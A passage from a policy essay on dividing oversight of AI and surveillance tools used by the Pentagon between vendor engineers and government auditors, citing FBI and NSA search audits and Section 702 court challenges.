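These cuts strengthen the case for using vendor staff as additional observers, but they also make those observers less useful. An engineer who reports the Ohio searches needs an inspector general with enough staff to investigate and enough job security to risk angering the defense secretary.

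### Dividing the work

The NSA's alert list and the FBI's filter were software features that the lawyers checking the software either did not know about or did not understand. A vendor's engineer is more likely to know about such features and understand them, because she built or connected them. Her most useful duty may be to keep a complete list of the ways a tool can retrieve information about a person, and to certify that each one writes to the log. She could do this without reading anyone's searches, and it would give her company no say over operations, so most of the Pentagon's objections would not apply.

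The engineer would need someone to check her list of routes, since she might have left one out by mistake. A government auditor could ask her to run ten harmless test searches by each route and then look for all of them in the log. If anyone had tried this at the FBI, it would probably have exposed the filter in an afternoon. The test needs both people because the auditor may not know that a route exists, and the engineer may have reasons not to mention it.

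Vendor staff are also the right people to tune classifiers, find out what those classifiers miss and build warnings into the tool. The FBI's audit office had a contractor develop a program that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk before anyone runs it. Some officials worried that users would trust the rating too much and drop searches they were entitled to run, so someone would need to watch how analysts respond to such ratings.

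Government auditors should decide whether a search was lawful. To judge the 18 FBI searches that lacked a factual basis, a lawyer had to know what linked each person to a foreign power. That information would usually be in a case file, which no vendor should expect to see. Auditors can also question the analyst, recommend discipline and, with the right approvals, see compartmented information. Auditors do not have to be civil servants, and half of the six people in the FBI's national security audit unit were contractors working for the auditors. The Pentagon could likewise hire AI specialists to work for its auditors, from a firm that does not sell it a model.

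Deciding whether a permitted use has drifted into a forbidden one takes both the engineer's knowledge and the auditor's. The engineer knows that the smuggling tool began with foreign phones and now takes in files from Ohio, and the auditor can find out whether anyone authorised the change. A joint review every three months, using the log, would suit such a gradual change better than a single alarm.

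Government auditors and a company engineer can do little about a programme that the defense secretary has approved, because the auditors work for the government, which can also send the engineer home. Surveillance law offers one model for handling such a programme. A communications company that receives a Section 702 directive may challenge it before the surveillance court, and the government may ask the court to compel the company to obey. Newsday reported in June that companies might stop cooperating once Section 702 had lapsed, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the court could still hold them in contempt.

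Yahoo fought a directive under an earlier version of the law in 2008 and lost. Its refusal still led to a review of the programme by judges, who could read the secret papers and whose decision bound both sides. An AI company that objects to a classified use of its model has no such court to go to, and Congress would have to create one.
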